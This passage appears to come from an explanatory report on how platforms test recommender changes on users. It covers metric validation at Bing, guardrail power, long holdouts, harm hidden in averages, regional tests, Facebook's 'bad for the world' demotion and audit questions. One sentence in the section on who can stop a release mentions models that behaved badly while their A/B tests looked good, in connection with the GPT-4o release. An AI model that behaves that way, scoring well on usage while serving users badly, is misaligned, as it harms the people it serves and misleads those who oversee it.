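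The team ran two experiments with American X users in 2025. In the first, 141 people compared two feeds drawn from their own recommended posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time, and those who changed several did so about 62% of the time.

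Among people who could adjust all 19 weights, the order of the new feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06). X evidently doesn't sort posts by the values its users choose. This doesn't mean that X works against those values, because a random order would give a similar correlation. The experiments measured whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they enjoyed it, kept using it or felt better for it. In the study by Milli and colleagues, people who chose tweet by tweet mostly removed attacks on their own side, and a feed built on chosen values could become one-sided in a similar way.

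### Checking that a metric points the right way

These signals are all proxies, so a company needs to know whether a rise in one means that users are better off. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* says that a metric needs directionality and sensitivity. Directionality means that the metric rises when the product gets better for users and falls when the product gets worse, and sensitivity means that a test can detect the change.

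*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing evaluates its metrics. Bing keeps a collection of past experiments that a panel has labelled as good or bad for users, including some in which a bug is known to have hurt users. The panel considers user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics, because labels based only on those metrics would make the metrics look better than they are. To assess a new metric, analysts compute it for every experiment in the collection and count how often it changed significantly in the direction the label implies.

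Bing's labels roughly measure each change's effect on the user, so the company can use them to estimate whether ρ, the correlation between that effect and the effect on a given metric, is positive. An ordinary A/B test can't show this. The relation was negative for ad clicks, queries per user and queries per session, so a rise in any of these usually meant a worse experience for users.

Sessions per user ranked last among the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, because it so rarely changed enough for a test to detect. A small change in a metric's definition can make it much more useful. Bing had measured effort by the time until a user's first click. When it counted only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds, the metric agreed with the label in three times as many experiments.

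Bing mostly scores a metric by its correct verdicts and ignores the wrong ones, because other metrics will alert analysts to them. A company that wants to avoid harm should count both. Suppose that in 100 labelled experiments, metric A gives 30 correct verdicts and 12 wrong ones, while metric B gives 20 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Bing's method would score metric A higher, even though more than a quarter of its verdicts are wrong.

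Labelling is also easier for search than for entertainment. A panel can usually agree whether a page of results answers a query, but may not agree whether another hour of videos did someone good. A video service could label its experiments by letting users decide in advance whether to keep each new feature, then check its everyday metrics against their choices.

### Guardrails that can detect harm

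*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a handful to decide on a release. With 200 guardrail metrics and the usual 5% threshold, about ten will show a significant change by chance even if the new version has no effect. Other metrics change for harmless reasons. When MSN began opening links in a new tab, the average load time of its home page rose by 8.3% because people no longer returned to it with the back button. Those returns load quickly, so without them the slower first visits made up more of the average.

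A guardrail that misses real harm is worse for users than one that raises a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A survey with 1,000 answers in each group has about a 20% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 SD. A team that treats "no significant change" as a pass will therefore release about four in five of the changes that do this much harm. An 80% chance of detection would take about 6,300 answers per group.

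The team can instead require evidence that a change is safe, releasing it only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss larger than a set margin. With 1,000 answers per group and a measured effect of zero, the interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.09 SD. If the margin were 0.05 SD, the team would need to collect more answers before it could release the change.

Asking about something specific also helps. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works", explaining that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but hard to raise teenagers' general wellbeing. When Instagram hid like counts in an internal study, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change.

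### How long to keep a holdout

Google needed months to measure how people learned to ignore ads, and the full effect of quality signals can take as long to appear. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group. After a month these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

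A company that decided after two or three weeks would probably have got both cases wrong. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by a group of researchers and technologists, proposes that platforms always keep some users in holdout groups for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent party audit them. Nobody has published when in those two years Facebook's result changed direction, so even 12 months may be too short for some effects.

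People in long holdouts go without improvements. This matters little for a new button, but withholding a feature that reduces bullying leaves some people exposed to bullying it could have prevented, so the group should be small and the company should end the test once the benefit is clear. Both of these tests measured only how much people used the product, so they are good evidence that people eventually tire of clickbait, but they provide no evidence about content that people regret and keep coming back to.

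### When the average hides the harm

Suppose a change makes 99% of users better off by 1 unit each and costs the other 1% 40 units each. The average effect is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 40 = +0.59

The typical user also gains, so the release looks good in any summary of the whole group. But on a service with 100 million users, a million people would be seriously worse off. Cunningham and colleagues cite diet videos, which may be fine for most people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder.

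The company may already have enough data to find this harm. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 100 units and each group in the test has a million users. The team can then measure the average effect to within about 0.3 units, so the gain is clear. Each group also contains about 10,000 of the people who are harmed, enough to measure the effect on them to within about 3 units. The team could easily detect a loss of 40 units among them if it knew which users to look at.

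To detect harm to the people most at risk, a testing programme has to choose groups before the test, such as the heaviest users, the youngest, or people who are often online at three in the morning. If it can't identify the people at risk, it can check whether more users give very low ratings or use the app all night under the new version than under the old one. This comparison can't show how much any one person lost, because no user experiences both versions at once. Testing 100 groups at the 5% threshold will produce about five false alarms, so the team should check any bad result on new users.

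Platforms disagree about how common such differences are. At the workshop, several said they often saw large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others thought most changes affected everyone in about the same proportion. Effects clearly differed widely in Kalra's experiment in India, where turning off personalised ranking reduced toxic content for some users and increased it for others.

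Once the company knows who is at risk, it may be able to protect them without withholding the change from everyone else. In the example, giving the change only to the 99% who benefit raises the average gain from 0.59 to 0.99 and removes the harm. YouTube has described changing its recommender to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than among users on average. But to protect people this way, a company may have to infer sensitive facts about their health.

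### When users affect each other

An ordinary test misses harm that users do to each other, because the harm reaches both the users who get the change and those who don't. A company can reduce this problem by assigning whole regions, or networks of people who mostly interact with each other. Suppose a new ranking leads each user who gets it to write two more insulting comments a month. Only one of two equal-sized regions gets the ranking, and 80% of people's comments go to others in their own region. People in the treated region then receive 1.6 more insults a month, and people in the other region receive 0.4 more. The difference of 1.2 is smaller than the true effect of 2, but the company can detect it. A regional test can also capture changes in what local newspapers and politicians write, since they have a reason to write for the new ranking if it reaches most of their audience. The Prosocial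 Ranking Challenge team expects its rankings to have larger effects if a whole platform adopts them, and a regional test could check this.

With only two regions, a local election or a heatwave could explain any difference, so a real test needs many more. It is also less precise than an ordinary test of the same size, because people in the same place tend to resemble each other. If a company assigns a million users in 1,000 networks of 1,000, and the correlation between members of the same network is just 0.01, the test is about as informative as one with 91,000 independent users:

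1,000,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 91,000

Regional tests are therefore too expensive for every new button, and make most sense for large changes to ranking.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

A company that measures harm well still has to decide what to do when a safer product gets less use. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a case in which Facebook had most of the information it needed. The company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict these ratings and ranked the worst posts lower.

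In early tests the model reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved this version.

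Roose and colleagues give no figures for either effect, so outsiders can't judge how much Facebook gave up to keep its sessions. The lost visits might have returned in a longer test, as visits did when Facebook sent fewer notifications. People might also have valued those visits, since a post can be bad for the world and enjoyable to read. More data could have narrowed these possibilities, but someone would still have had to decide how many visits a less harmful feed was worth.

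Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the *New York Times* had no authority over decisions. Two people familiar with the discussions said that policy executives had vetoed one tool for a reason other than growth. The tool would have notified users who had interacted with false news, and the executives feared that it would mostly notify people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said instead that the tool had not been as effective as hoped.

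### Who can stop a release

Staff inside the company can act fastest because they see the results before users see the product. But if the account of the vetoed tool is right, a veto can also stop a safeguard. After the GPT-4o release, OpenAI promised to block models that behaved badly even when their A/B tests looked good. Such a promise is more credible if the people who decide are not judged on how much the product is used. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to publish the metrics they use to assess their recommendation teams, which would let outsiders check whether those teams are judged on usage.

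An outside auditor doesn't have to meet the company's growth targets, but usually arrives after the release and examines only what a contract or law specifies. An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own procedures will pass a company whose procedures measure only time spent, so the audit has to cover the choice of metrics too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms disclose their ranking weights and how they measure long-term value to users, and that they measure and publish the harm to groups at particular risk.

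Academic researchers can ask questions that neither the company nor its auditor has thought of. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that in the studies of the 2020 US election, Meta prepared the raw data with its own code, which the academics reviewed and approved, and both sides analysed the results. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, found that Meta had provided virtually all the data the academics asked for and had not tried to influence the research. This is a good record, but the project depended on Meta's willingness to take part.

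Researchers can use browser extensions to run experiments without a platform's permission. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), argue that fear of lawsuits and lost revenue limits what platforms are willing to test, and that outsiders can fill some of the gap. Researchers can also use automated accounts that pose as users. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used them to study YouTube's controls. But extensions reach thousands of people rather than millions, and automated accounts can't be used to measure users' regret. Neither method gives researchers access to the company's past experiments.

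The law so far regulates these tests only indirectly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, but it does not prescribe particular experiments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) applies the institute's proposals to the Act and defines long-term value by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which is close to what the reflective self wants in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

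In February 2025, the UK regulator Ofcom issued codes of practice that recommend ways to comply with the Online Safety Act. Its consultation draft had included a section on testing recommender systems. The codes concern illegal content, so they don't deal with lost sleep or regretted hours. The 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* objects that even the largest and riskiest companies won't always have to include product test results in their risk assessments.

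If the law required every large platform to run and report the same tests, such as a 12-month holdout, a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by not looking for harm, as it can when research is voluntary.

### Questions for an assessor

A regulator, auditor or board member could put these questions to any company that tests its products on users:

1. Which metric decides whether a change is released, and in which past experiments did it rise although users were worse off?
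2. Did the company choose its survey questions because they capture what matters to users, or because they predict return visits?
3. How small a loss could each guardrail detect, and does an inconclusive result count as a pass?
4. How long does the longest holdout run, and does anyone survey the people who have left?
5. What happened to minors, the heaviest users and people who were already doing badly?
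6. Could the change have harmed people in the control group, or people who don't use the product at all?
7. What was the last change that raised the main metric and was still rejected to protect users? The records of that decision are worth more than a written policy.
8. Who can block a release, and does their pay or promotion depend on how much people use the product?
9. Who outside the company can see the unfavourable results, and can the company stop them from publishing?
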